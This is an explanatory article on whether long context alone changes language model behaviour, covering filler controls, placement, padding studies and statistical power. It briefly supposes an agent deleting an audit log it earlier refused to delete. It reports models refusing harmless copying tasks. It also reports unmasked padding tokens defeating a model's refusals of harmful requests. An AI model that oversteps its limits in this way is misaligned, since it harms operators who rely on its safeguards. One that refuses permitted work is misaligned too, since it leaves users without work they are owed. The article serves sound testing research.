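# Whether long contexts by themselves change language model behaviour: filler controls and small-sample noise

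## What it means for length alone to change behaviour

The input to a language model can be a one-line question or a whole repository of code. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that many models answer less accurately as the input grows. Some models also decline to answer more often. Length itself may not be the cause, because long inputs nearly always differ from short ones in other ways. They contain more material to search and more that could mislead, and they often involve a harder task. To test whether length alone changes a model's behaviour, researchers usually take a fixed task and add filler (or padding), which is text whose only purpose is to make the prompt longer.

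### Tokens, context windows and attention

Models process text in tokens, which may be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens is about 75 English words, so 30,000 tokens is about 22,500 words, the length of a short novella. Context length is the number of tokens in a model's input. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can work with in one request.

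That ceiling has risen fast. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) noted that developers had often trained models with windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens. Windows of 32,000 and even 100,000 tokens were new at the time. By 2026 a flagship model accepts about ten times the larger figure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Two Claude models have a million-token window at no extra price per token, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*.

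The size of a model's context window is the amount of text it will accept, and is a poor guide to how well the model will work with that text. In tests for *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% on a text-search benchmark at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. Larger and newer models show a similar but milder decline. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that scores on olympiad mathematics problems fell by 9% to 15% across four models when the same problems came with additional context. The models also wrote much less reasoning before answering, in some conditions 74% fewer tokens on average.

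The design of current language models gives reasons to expect length alone to have some effect. Nearly all of them are transformers, which are built around attention. As a transformer processes each token, it draws on other tokens in the input and gives each of them a weight. The weights add up to a fixed total, so added text takes part of that total unless the model gives it no weight. Dilution means that the relevant text's share of the input, or of the model's attention, falls as other text is added.

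Attention by itself also does not account for word order, so the model needs position numbers, which record where each token stands. Many designs use them mainly to work out how far apart two tokens are. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 engineering post from Anthropic, points out that short texts are more common than long ones in training data, so models are trained less on linking distant parts of a long input. Developers can stretch a model's position numbers to cover longer inputs than it was trained on, but this makes the positions somewhat less precise. The post does not test this explanation.

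### One short question, padded to 30,000 tokens

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) includes a small example. A prompt sets x1 to 100 and x2 equal to x1, then asks for x3, which is x2 plus 46. The model answers 146. With 25,000 spaces between the problem and a restatement of the question, the model correctly works out that x2 is 100, but then writes that it does not have the value of x2 and cannot answer. This example illustrates the failure but does not show how often it happens.

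Suppose an experimenter pads a 60-token prompt in the same place until it reaches 30,000 tokens, the maximum length in Du and colleagues' padding experiments. This single edit changes at least four properties of the input.

| Property of the input | Short prompt | Padded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | 60 | 30,000 |
| Distance between the facts and the final question | next to each other | about 29,940 tokens |
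| The task's share of the input | 100% | 0.2% |
| Content the model reads | an arithmetic problem | an arithmetic problem and whatever the filler is |

If accuracy now falls, any of the four could be responsible. The model may have trouble linking the question to facts so far back, or it may have spread its attention over the filler. If the filler is a set of essays, something in them may have misled the model, or the prompt may look more like a request for literary comment than for a sum. The token count itself may also matter, and only that would be an effect of length alone.

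### Can only the token count change?

Strictly speaking, length cannot change alone, because every added token has some content and a place in the input, and it pushes other tokens to new positions. Putting the padding in front of the whole task keeps the facts and the question together, but they still make up a smaller share of the input. Copying the task over and over keeps the share of relevant text at 100%, though no ordinary user would write such a prompt. Blank spaces carry almost no content, yet 25,000 of them in a row are a strange input. If a model's internals are open, an experimenter can hide the filler from attention while still counting it in the position numbers. This removes both content and dilution, but it is debatable whether a model that cannot attend to 29,940 filler tokens has a long input in any useful sense.

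Because nobody can run the ideal experiment, researchers approximate it with several imperfect comparisons, each of which holds one or two of the other properties constant. If performance drops in all of them, including those whose filler is very unlikely to mislead, length is the most likely common cause. If it drops with essays but not with blanks, the essays caused the drop. A result from one kind of filler combines the effect of length with the effect of that filler, and more data of the same kind can't separate them.

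Studies of content likewise need to hold length constant. Suppose a model behaves oddly after 30,000 tokens of angry conversation. Comparing it with the same model on a short prompt doesn't show whether the anger or the length caused the behaviour. A context-fill control removes the difference in length by replacing the conversation with neutral filler of the same length.

Separating the effects of distance, dilution and content is useful to someone who wants to fix the fault or predict behaviour with an untested kind of text. Someone deciding whether to paste a 200-page contract into a prompt only needs to know the total effect.

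### Accuracy and refusal rate

Most studies of long inputs measure either accuracy or refusal rate. Accuracy is the share of test items that a model gets right, under some rule for what counts as right. Liu and colleagues, for example, accepted a response if it contained any of the known correct answers. Refusal rate is the share of items on which the model declines to do what the prompt asks. Safety tests usually use harmful requests, for which developers want a high refusal rate, but refusing a harmless request is a failure.

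Accuracy and refusal rates overlap because a refusal can be scored as a wrong answer. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) asked models questions whose only permitted answers were "True" and "False". As inputs grew, the models increasingly replied that the text did not contain enough information, and the study scored those replies as wrong. Another team could reasonably have scored them as refusals, and the same responses would then have produced a rising refusal rate and a flatter accuracy curve. A fall in accuracy with length may therefore mean that a model reasons worse or that it declines to answer more often.

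### Why the cause matters for safety

Many refusal tests consist of a single harmful request, a sentence or two long. Anthropic defines an agent as a language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. Each turn adds to the agent's context, including files it has opened, search results, error messages and its own earlier output. Some tasks run for hours. A refusal rate measured on one-sentence prompts may not hold at the four-hundredth step of such a run.

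An agent might refuse to delete an audit log at step 5 and then delete it at step 400. The 200,000 tokens in between may have made it follow its instructions less reliably simply because there were so many of them. In that case a tester could easily reproduce the lapse by putting irrelevant text before the request, and the operator could reduce the risk by keeping contexts short. Or the cause may be something specific in those tokens, such as repeated pressure from the user, an earlier small breach that went unpunished, or a document that contained its own instructions. Then the test with irrelevant text would miss the problem and falsely reassure the tester. Shortening the context might not help much either, because the usual method, which Anthropic calls compaction, has the model summarise its history and start again from the summary, and a good summary could well preserve whatever caused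 the lapse.

### From "lost in the middle" to "context rot"

The early work studied how accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in the input. Liu and colleagues gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which held the answer. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when that passage came first or last and lower in between. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo fell by more than 20% in the worst positions, to below the 56.1% it scored with no passages. Versions of a model with a larger context window did no better than the standard ones on inputs that fitted both.

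Later work has not always found the U shape. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the most recent text, and that the middle of a long input was often a better place for the answer than the start. The 2023 design also had a weakness as evidence on length. Liu and colleagues lengthened inputs by adding the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant to the question among those that did not contain the answer, so the longer inputs in their main experiment also contained more distractors.

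Levy and colleagues objected that earlier benchmarks had changed the task along with the length, so they tried to keep it the same. They wrote 300 true-or-false problems that each required two facts, and padded every problem to lengths between 250 and 3,000 tokens. Average accuracy across five models fell from 0.92 to 0.68, at lengths far below the models' input limits.

In the same year, *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the context windows that developers advertised with the lengths at which models still worked well. It tested 17 models on 13 synthetic tasks, with 500 examples per task at each length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The pass mark was 85.6%, the score of an older small model on short inputs. All 17 models advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only ten passed at that length. GPT-4, with an advertised window of 128,000, passed up to 64,000. One model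 with an advertised window of one million tokens failed even at 4,000. These results show that advertised windows can overstate the length a model handles well, but they do not isolate the effect of length. In one task, for example, the model has to pick out the most common words in a list, and longer lists contain more uncommon words, which makes the task harder.

The phrase "context rot" spread with a July 2025 report from Chroma, which makes a database for search and retrieval. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and concluded that performance becomes less reliable as inputs grow, even on simple tasks. Within months, Anthropic's engineers were using the phrase as an established term. Chroma has a commercial interest in the finding, because its product selects a little text for a prompt so that customers don't have to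 send it all, but the company did publish its code.

Most of the experiments hid one sentence (the "needle") in a long text (the "haystack") and asked a question that the sentence answers. Hong and colleagues used eight lengths and eleven needle positions, and varied four further things:

- how closely the wording of the needle resembled the question;
- whether the haystack also held zero, one or four near-miss sentences;
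- whether the haystack consisted of essays or research papers;
- whether its sentences stood in their original order or a random one.

Performance fell faster with length when the needle (the passage containing the answer) was less similar to the question. Near misses, which resembled the needle but didn't answer the question, did more damage in longer inputs. The needle's position made no notable difference, contrary to the 2023 result.

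Hong and colleagues held the needle and question fixed while the haystack grew, and took this to isolate input size as the main cause of the decline, but their results show that content also matters at a fixed length. Models did better when the haystack's sentences were shuffled, which leaves its length and nearly all of its words unchanged. Changing the needle's topic relative to the haystack also moved scores, clearly in the essays and barely in the research papers. The decline measured with longer and longer essays therefore reflects the added essay content as well as the added tokens. Length may still do harm, but the needle experiments cannot show how much of the decline it causes.

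Two further tests in the report have the same problem more plainly. One asked models 306 questions about past chats, giving them either only the relevant excerpts (about 300 tokens) or the full history (about 113,000 tokens). Scores were much lower with the full history, but the model then also had to find the relevant parts, and some of the irrelevant text looked relevant. Much of the gap for the Claude models came from replies saying that the text didn't contain the answer. The other test asked models to copy out a word repeated up to 10,000 times with one different word among the repeats, so a longer input also required a longer output. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of these harmless copying tasks and GPT-4.1 declined 2.55%, typically from about 2,500 words upward. Hong and colleagues excluded these refusals from the scores.

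The report lacked a comparison in which the added text was blank or hidden from the model. Du and colleagues ran both comparisons later that year.

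## What different fillers hold fixed, and where they are placed

Experimenters can use at least nine kinds of filler, including blank space and hidden text. Each kind changes different properties of the input besides its length, so a drop in accuracy means something different for each. The filler's position in the prompt also matters, sometimes more than its content.

### Nine kinds of filler

Neutral filler is visible text that is irrelevant to the task and does not resemble its evidence. Whitespace, a repeated sentence, random tokens, pseudo-words and unrelated prose are usually neutral. Competing filler resembles or contradicts the task's evidence. Related prose and other tasks are usually competing filler. Masked filler is hidden from the model and counts only towards the position numbers.

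| Filler | What stays as in the short prompt | What changes besides length | How it can fail as a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | The facts and topics in the prompt | The task's share of the input; the look of the page | The tokeniser may merge spaces, which leaves the input shorter than planned |
| A repeated sentence | Nearly all the content, since only the first copy adds any | The task's share; heavy repetition | The model may continue the repetition or comment on it |
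| Random tokens | The number of meaningful statements | The task's share; the input no longer resembles normal text | Stray fragments can form words or numbers, and the oddity itself may do the harm |
| Pseudo-words | The number of meaningful statements | The task's share; the apparent language of the prompt | The model may try to translate or decode them |
| Unrelated prose | The naturalness of the language; the number of plausible answers | The task's share; the topic | A passage may hold a useful or misleading detail, or look like the thing to discuss |
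| Related prose | The topic and vocabulary | The task's share; the number of places where the answer might be | The search becomes harder, so the result mixes distraction with length |
| Other tasks | The format, and often the topic | The number of questions that invite an answer | The model may answer the wrong question |
| Copies of the target text | The content and the share of relevant text | Repetition; the number of chances to read the evidence | Repetition may help the model and hide a harm from length |
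| Masked filler | Everything the model can read, and the task's share of attention | The position numbers | The model never processes the added text as input |

The less meaning a filler has, the less it resembles the text a model was trained on. Random tokens can't mislead a model with false facts, but a model may perform worse after 29,940 of them because the input is so odd, and a long contract wouldn't have that effect. Unrelated prose looks natural but has content. Pseudo-words ("the brindock sorfled a teem") are a compromise, since they look like prose but have no meaning. However, tokenisers tend to break unfamiliar words into more pieces, so a page of pseudo-words usually takes more tokens than a page of English.

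Copies of the target text are the only visible filler that avoids dilution. The last copy sits right next to the answer, so the distance between the target text and the answer hardly changes. Neither dilution nor distance could easily explain a drop in accuracy, but if accuracy held, the experimenter would learn little about ordinary long inputs. Copies of an unsafe text can serve the same purpose in tests of safety classifiers.

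In a model that uses position numbers only to compute distances between tokens, masked filler placed before the entire prompt should have no effect, because it doesn't change the distance between any visible tokens. Masked filler therefore has to be placed inside the prompt to test whether those distances matter.

### Before, after, around or between

Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens of facts followed by a 20-token question, and an experimenter adds 29,940 tokens of filler. Wherever the filler goes, the prompt is 30,000 tokens long and the task makes up 0.2% of it. But the facts are much farther from the question if the filler goes between them than if it goes before or after both.

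| Place of the filler | Filler tokens between facts and question | Filler tokens between question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 0 | 0 |
| After the task | 0 | 29,940 |
| Half before, half after | 0 | 14,970 |
| Between facts and question | 29,940 | 0 |

Any two of these layouts have the same token count and the same proportion of task text, so a difference in accuracy between them must come from distance or from a tendency of the model, such as attending mostly to the last text in the prompt. An experiment that compares a short prompt with only one padded layout can't separate a length effect from a distance effect. Filler placed before the task changes the fewest distances, but it still moves the task further from any instructions a developer put at the start.

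Order also matters because, in the transformers behind current chat models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The model therefore processes filler placed before a question without access to the question. When the filler comes after the question, the model can use those positions to work on the question, so the filler adds computation as well as length.

### The Context Rot Evaluation study

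In May 2026, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, varied filler, placement and length together, in a design they call Context Rot Evaluation. The main task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The target problem stood either at the very end of the prompt or in the middle, in prompts of about 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The three fillers ran from high to low overlap with the task:

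- other problems from the same collection with their worked solutions;
- other problems from the same collection without answers;
- neutral prose from Wikipedia and news articles.

The study tested five older models with all three fillers and four newer ones with only the two mathematical fillers. None of the nine models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each cell (one combination of model, filler, position and length) had 50 problems, so a single problem accounts for two percentage points.

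The study's headline figures are "drops". A drop is the accuracy in the middle minus the accuracy at the end for the same length and filler, so it measures the effect of placement. Measuring the effect of length requires comparing the padded scores with the scores without filler, which Zhang and colleagues report for the five older models.

| Accuracy at about 64,000 tokens | No filler | Neutral, task at end | Neutral, task in middle | Worked solutions, task in middle | Unanswered problems, task in middle |
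|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 92% | 90% | 58% | 0% | 4% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 100% | 98% | 100% | 8% | 4% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 96% | 86% | 72% | 56% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 76% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 92% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 60% |

Four of the five models scored within six points of their unpadded result when neutral prose came before the task. GLM-4.7-FlashX lost ten points, or five problems. This comparison comes closer than any other in the study to isolating the effect of length, and it shows little sign of harm on easy problems that most of these models nearly always solve.

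Surrounding the task with neutral prose clearly hurt only one of the five models, Qwen, which was also the smallest. Averaged over two random samples, its score dropped 4 points at 8,000 tokens, 29 at 32,000 and 30 at 64,000. GLM-4.7-FlashX dropped 14 points at 64,000 tokens, but that could be chance. The other three models stayed within four points at every length.

The mathematical fillers lowered scores far more. With worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash dropped 12 points at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000. DeepSeek-V3.2 did not drop at any length with worked solutions, but it dropped 22 points at the longest length when the surrounding problems had no answers. At 64,000 tokens of worked solutions, three of the four newer models were within four points of their end-position score, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the successor to the Flash model, dropped 32. With unanswered problems, all four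 newer models dropped between 16 and 56 points at every length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest drop was 32 points at 8,000 tokens, the shortest length, compared with 18 at 64,000. A pure length effect would not easily explain this pattern.

Among the older models, 76% of the errors with the task in the middle matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% with the task at the end. Much of that 22% is probably coincidence, because the answers are often small whole numbers. The higher rate in the middle suggests that the models often solved a filler problem instead of the task. Zhang and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate sensitivity to position from distraction by other questions. The neutral column in the table partly separates the two, and for MiMo-v2-Flash it shows almost no effect of position alone.

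They also tested whether repeating the task in the prompt restored accuracy. At 8,000 tokens, a second copy at the end of the prompt brought all nine models back to within four points of their end-position accuracy. A second copy next to the first in the middle helped unevenly, raising Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92% but leaving Qwen at 4%. At 64,000 tokens, accuracy fully recovered with the copy at the end in two of the four models that had dropped, while Qwen remained 10 points short and GLM-4.7-FlashX 12 points short. A copy at the end makes the task more recent, frequent and prominent, so the test shows that the models can still do the problem but not why they failed before.

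A smaller test used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, at 8,000 tokens. All nine models did worse, by 6 to 40 points, when the target question was in the middle of worked solutions, although only Qwen's result remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With unanswered questions as filler, three models did badly even when the target question came at the end. MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 100% without filler to 54%. Someone who tested only that filler and placement might well have attributed the 46-point drop to the 8,000 tokens of context.

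Before running these experiments, Zhang and colleagues audited 11 existing benchmarks for long inputs. The original needle-in-a-haystack test and RULER vary the target's position as a main part of their design, but only for retrieval and similar tasks. Two synthetic reasoning benchmarks, BABILong and LongReason, partly control position, and InfiniteBench controls it in some subtasks. The remaining six (LongBench, SCROLLS, ZeroSCROLLS, L-Eval, LooGLE and 100-LongBench) use natural documents and don't control position. None of the 11 controls position, filler content and length together for reasoning. A decline with length on any of them could therefore come partly from where the relevant text appeared.

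### Many short texts in one prompt

Long inputs often contain many items to process, such as customer reviews, so the amount of work grows with the length. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (March 2026) tried to separate the two in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*. They gave sixteen models between 2 and 2,000 short texts or numbers at once and asked for a total, such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that every model had got right when given one at a time. Success declined slowly at first and then sharply, to below 20% at 2,000 items.

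In the test of length, every item carried a block of noise made up of seven repeats of a few bland sentences about the grass, the sky and the sun. The noise raised the average length from about 136 to 326 tokens per item. The test covered seven of the eight tasks, the open models and the cheaper closed ones. For a given number of items, success was broadly similar with and without the noise. Moving the noise to the start, middle or a random point of each item made no substantial difference either.

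A correlation analysis that also used sets of unusually long and unusually short items gave the same result. Success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and at −0.37 with total length. When Chen and colleagues held the number of items constant, the correlation with length ranged from about −0.05 to 0.12, and no value differed reliably from zero.

This is decent evidence that the workload matters more than the length in this kind of task, but it is much weaker evidence about long contexts in general. With two items, the noise lengthens a prompt from about 270 tokens to 650, which is still short. With 100 items, it lengthens the prompt from roughly 13,600 tokens to 32,600. That is a more useful comparison, but still only a factor of 2.4, whereas a padding experiment may lengthen a prompt five-hundredfold. With 1,000 items, the prompts are long, at about 136,000 and 326,000 tokens,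 but success is already so low that further harm would be hard to see. The noise also came in small pieces, inside markers that labelled it as irrelevant, and ordinary long documents don't provide that help. Chen and colleagues caution that they did not test extremely large inputs, and that a stronger length effect might appear there.

### Filler that improves answers

The filler described so far was harmless or harmful, but filler can also help. In 2023 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an early test of this, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*. The idea was that a model might use meaningless tokens for extra computation before it answers. Each prompt gave three solved examples and told the model to count to some number, or recite part of the alphabet, and then answer without showing any working.

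The results were mostly negative. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not improve on mathematics and often miscounted. The GPT-3 family did not improve on a broader set of reasoning tasks. GPT-4 improved by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K but did not improve on number sequences, and its results on addition and common divisors were noisy. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (*Let's Think Dot by Dot*, 2024) warned against extending the negative results to larger models, since nobody knew whether the limit came from the design of transformers or only from their size at the time.

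Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood later confirmed the warning when he found gains in several recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that in his tests, adding 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18% to 34% on questions that require a chain of three facts.

Brauer and colleagues tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Each prompt gave five examples and then a question, all in the same format, with filler between the question and the word "Answer". The filler was a row of dots, a counting sequence or the alphabet.

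| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter from a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

With counting filler, 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers changed from wrong to right. The net gain in the first row is only three points, so some other answers must have changed from right to wrong. An item whose outcome differs between two conditions is called a flip, and accuracy can change little even when there are many flips.

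Filler in front of the question gave no gain on these tasks. Brauer and colleagues compared scrambled and orderly counts and alphabets on one task, and the scrambled ones gave smaller gains. The benefit levelled off and then declined when the filler was very long. At one middle layer of DeepSeek V3, the answer position's attention to the question fell from about 16% to between 3% and 4% when filler was present, and much of the difference went to the filler, which had itself drawn on the question. When Brauer and colleagues transplanted the filler's internal state from one problem into another, the first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, which shows that the dots carried information about the problem.

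Filler used as a control may therefore affect performance even when it appears empty, and the total effect of padding can combine a gain and a loss. The gains come from tens or hundreds of tokens of filler, on questions the model must answer without written reasoning. They are unlikely to offset a large loss at 30,000 tokens in a model that can reason at length. At the short end of a length curve (a score plotted against context length), they could easily raise the baseline and make the later decline look steeper.

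The choice of filler tokens also matters. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared 17 fillers of equal length and found that those that hurt a Qwen model's performance most when the prompt had no solved examples helped most when it had ten. In a newer Qwen model, lists of animals or colours cut multiplication accuracy from about 91% to near zero, as the model wrote at length instead of giving the required short answer.

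### Practical faults

Some apparent length effects come from faults in the test setup. The most common faults are easy to check for if the experimenter does so before looking at the results.

- Tokenisers count differently. In the models that Brauer and colleagues used, a dot with its space is one token and the numeral 5 is two, so "100 filler items" can mean quite different lengths. Some tokenisers also merge long runs of spaces. The remedy is to measure every prompt with the tokeniser of the model that will read it, as Baherwani and colleagues did.
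- The model may not receive the whole input. Some software cuts an overlong prompt without any warning, and the part it removes may be the question or the evidence. Chen and colleagues got explicit errors instead, mostly in a language-identification task whose non-English texts took more tokens, and they counted these as failures. An experimenter can compare the number of input tokens that the service reports with the number sent, and put a code word at each end of the filler to see whether the model can repeat both.
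- Room for the answer may run out. A model that reasons before it answers needs space for that too. Zhang and colleagues shortened the longest filler for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 60,000 tokens for this reason. They also repeated some tests with twice the output limit, and accuracy moved by six points at most.
- The filler may contain hints. A news article can mention the capital city that a question asks for, and a worked solution can show the method or happen to end in the right number. A text search for the correct answers catches the plain cases. A test that gives the model the question and the filler, but not the evidence, catches more.
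- Every item may share one filler text. A fixed text makes the comparison between items cleaner, and it guarantees that the filler holds no information about any particular item. But if that text happens to contain one distracting paragraph, the paragraph affects all the items at once, and adding more items won't average it out. Several texts of each kind, assigned to items at random, let the experimenter see how much the result depends on the text.

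Another fault involves "padding" in a different sense. To save time, a server often runs several prompts through a model as one batch, which requires them to have equal length. The software lengthens the shorter prompts with special pad tokens and supplies a mask that makes the model ignore them. If a programmer forgets to pass on the mask, the model treats the pad tokens as real input.

Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, deliberately reproduced this error by putting up to 128 unmasked pad tokens in front of prompts for ten open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Response quality fell sharply with four or more pads in both Llama 2 models and the smallest first-generation Qwen, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 eventually produced gibberish. The Gemma models held up well. In Llama 3.1 8B, measured social bias rose in some categories and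 fell in others.

Padding tokens also weakened refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused most of a set of 200 harmful requests when there were fewer than 32 padding tokens, but with 128 it gave harmful responses to 77.5% of them. This is better evidence about unfamiliar tokens than about length, because models are normally trained with padding masked and have no practice reading it.

In a length experiment, this fault would mostly affect the short prompts. If a batch holds one 30,000-token prompt and several of 60 tokens, each short prompt gets 29,940 padding tokens and the long one gets none. Without the mask, this padding would corrupt the short-prompt baseline, which could hide a real decline with length or make it look like an improvement. Running a few prompts both alone and in a mixed batch, with random sampling switched off, would expose the error, because the responses should be nearly identical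 if the mask is applied correctly.

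## How a small test set hides a real trend or invents one

A padding experiment can avoid all of these faults and still mislead, because a score from a few dozen items depends partly on luck. Zhang and colleagues used 50 problems per cell. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly at any context length, and an experimenter tests it at five lengths with 50 fresh questions at each. The five scores will almost never all be equal, even though length has no effect.

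### The standard error of a score

Each item scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If p is the probability of a right answer, the average score is also p. A right answer is 1 − p above that average and a wrong one is p below it, so the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

If the items are independent, their variances add up, and the number of right answers among n items has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one:

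standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true accuracy is 80% and the test has 50 items, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.0566, or 5.7 percentage points. In reasonably large samples, scores follow a roughly normal distribution, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. That margin is ±11.1 points here, so the model could easily score anywhere from 69% to 91%. With 20 items the margin is ±17.5 points, and with 1,000 it is ±2.5. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

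Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score. However, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

### A trend where there is none

The five scores in the example are independent draws from the same bell curve, which has a standard deviation of 5.66 points. The largest and smallest of five such draws differ by 2.33 standard deviations on average, or about 13 points. A typical result might therefore run from 74% at one length to 86% at another, even though length has no effect.

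Most readers first compare the scores for the shortest and longest prompts. The variance of the difference between two independent scores is the sum of their variances, so the difference has a standard error of √2 × 5.66, or 8 points. With 50 items, scores move in steps of 2 points, so the normal approximation for a gap of 10 or more uses a cutoff of 9, halfway between 8 and 10. That cutoff is 1.125 standard errors, and about 26% of a normal distribution lies beyond it, both tails combined. The shortest and longest prompts therefore differ by at least 10 points about a quarter of the time by chance. In half of those cases the longest prompts do worse, which looks like context rot.

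### A real decline that the test misses

Now suppose that length really does harm the model, and accuracy falls from 80% at the shortest length to 70% at the longest. The standard error of the difference is √(0.16/50 + 0.21/50), or 8.6 points. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which here requires a gap of about 1.96 × 8.6 = 17 points. The true fall is only 10 points, so the measured fall reaches 17 only when chance adds another seven, which happens about 21% of the time. In about 15% of such experiments, the longest prompts would score as well as the shortest or better.

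That 21% is the power of the test, the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Miller gives a general formula for the number of items this takes. With fresh items at each length and one answer per item, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 sets the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 the 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 70%, this is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 items at each length. For a fall to 75% it is 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of items, because the effect is squared in the formula.

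| Items per length | 95% margin at 80% accuracy | Average gap between best and worst of five lengths, no real effect | Chance of detecting a fall to 70% | Chance of detecting a fall to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±17.5 points | 21 points | 11% | 6% |
| 50 | ±11.1 points | 13 points | 21% | 9% |
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 9 points | 38% | 13% |
| 290 | ±4.6 points | 5 points | 80% | 30% |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 3 points | over 99% | 76% |

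These figures come from comparing only the shortest and longest contexts, on different items. An experimenter who uses the same items at every length, or fits a slope through all five scores, usually needs fewer. But if a study with 50 new items at each length finds "no significant effect of length", that is only weak evidence that length has no effect, because the study would probably have missed a 10-point fall and almost certainly a 5-point one.

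### Why significant results from weak tests exaggerate

A weak test exaggerates the effects it finds. In the example, a true 10-point fall is statistically significant only if it is measured as about 17 points or more. The significant measurements average about 22 points, more than twice the true fall. If experimenters publish only their significant results, readers will see declines of around 20 points, even if every calculation is correct.

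A significant result can also point in the wrong direction. If accuracy truly falls by only 2 points, a test with 50 items per length gives a significant result about 6% of the time, and roughly one in four of those results shows accuracy rising with length. Statisticians call an exaggerated effect a Type M (magnitude) error and an effect in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) is the main early study of statistical power in language research, and it predates today's chatbots. In one example, a new model is truly 2 points better than the old one, and the two agree on 90% of items. With a 500-item test set, the power, or chance of detecting the improvement, is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the improvement by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power rises to nearly 80%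 and the factor falls to 1.1.

Card and colleagues then examined GLUE, a set of language tests on which researchers were competing for small gains. On the three smallest test sets, the average improvement that papers claimed was well below the smallest one the test could reliably detect. The smallest set, WNLI, had 147 items and could reliably detect only improvements of about 5.3 points or more, while the average claim was 1.7. They estimated that only 46% of the claims they examined came from comparisons with adequate statistical power. This estimate relies on a statistical model of how much rival systems' answers overlapped, because most papers had reported no significance test on the test set. Human evaluations of model output had a similar problem. At one 2019 conference, 69% of them used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design (three raters and 100 items) could detect only large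 differences.

Test sets have not generally grown since then. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that researchers increasingly rely on small specialised benchmarks because expert-written questions are expensive. Their examples include one with 75 machine-learning competitions and another with 15 mathematics problems. Long prompts add to the expense, since 1,000 items at 100,000 tokens each use 100 million input tokens for a single point on the curve.

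### Many curves, and some striking ones

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to one comparison that the experimenter chose in advance. Five lengths allow ten pairwise comparisons. If the experimenter picks the best and worst lengths from the curve and tests that pair, the difference will pass the usual threshold about 29% of the time even when length has no effect.

Each added combination of model and filler produces another curve, and with it another chance of a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues tested 23 combinations. In a hypothetical experiment of that size, with no real effects and one independent test per curve at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²³, or 69%. With 50 fresh items per length, about six of the 23 curves would show a gap of at least 10 points between the shortest and longest lengths, and the widest gap would typically be about 17 points. Someone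 could easily write a paper about that one curve and look for a reason why that filler affects that model, even though the gap is due to chance.

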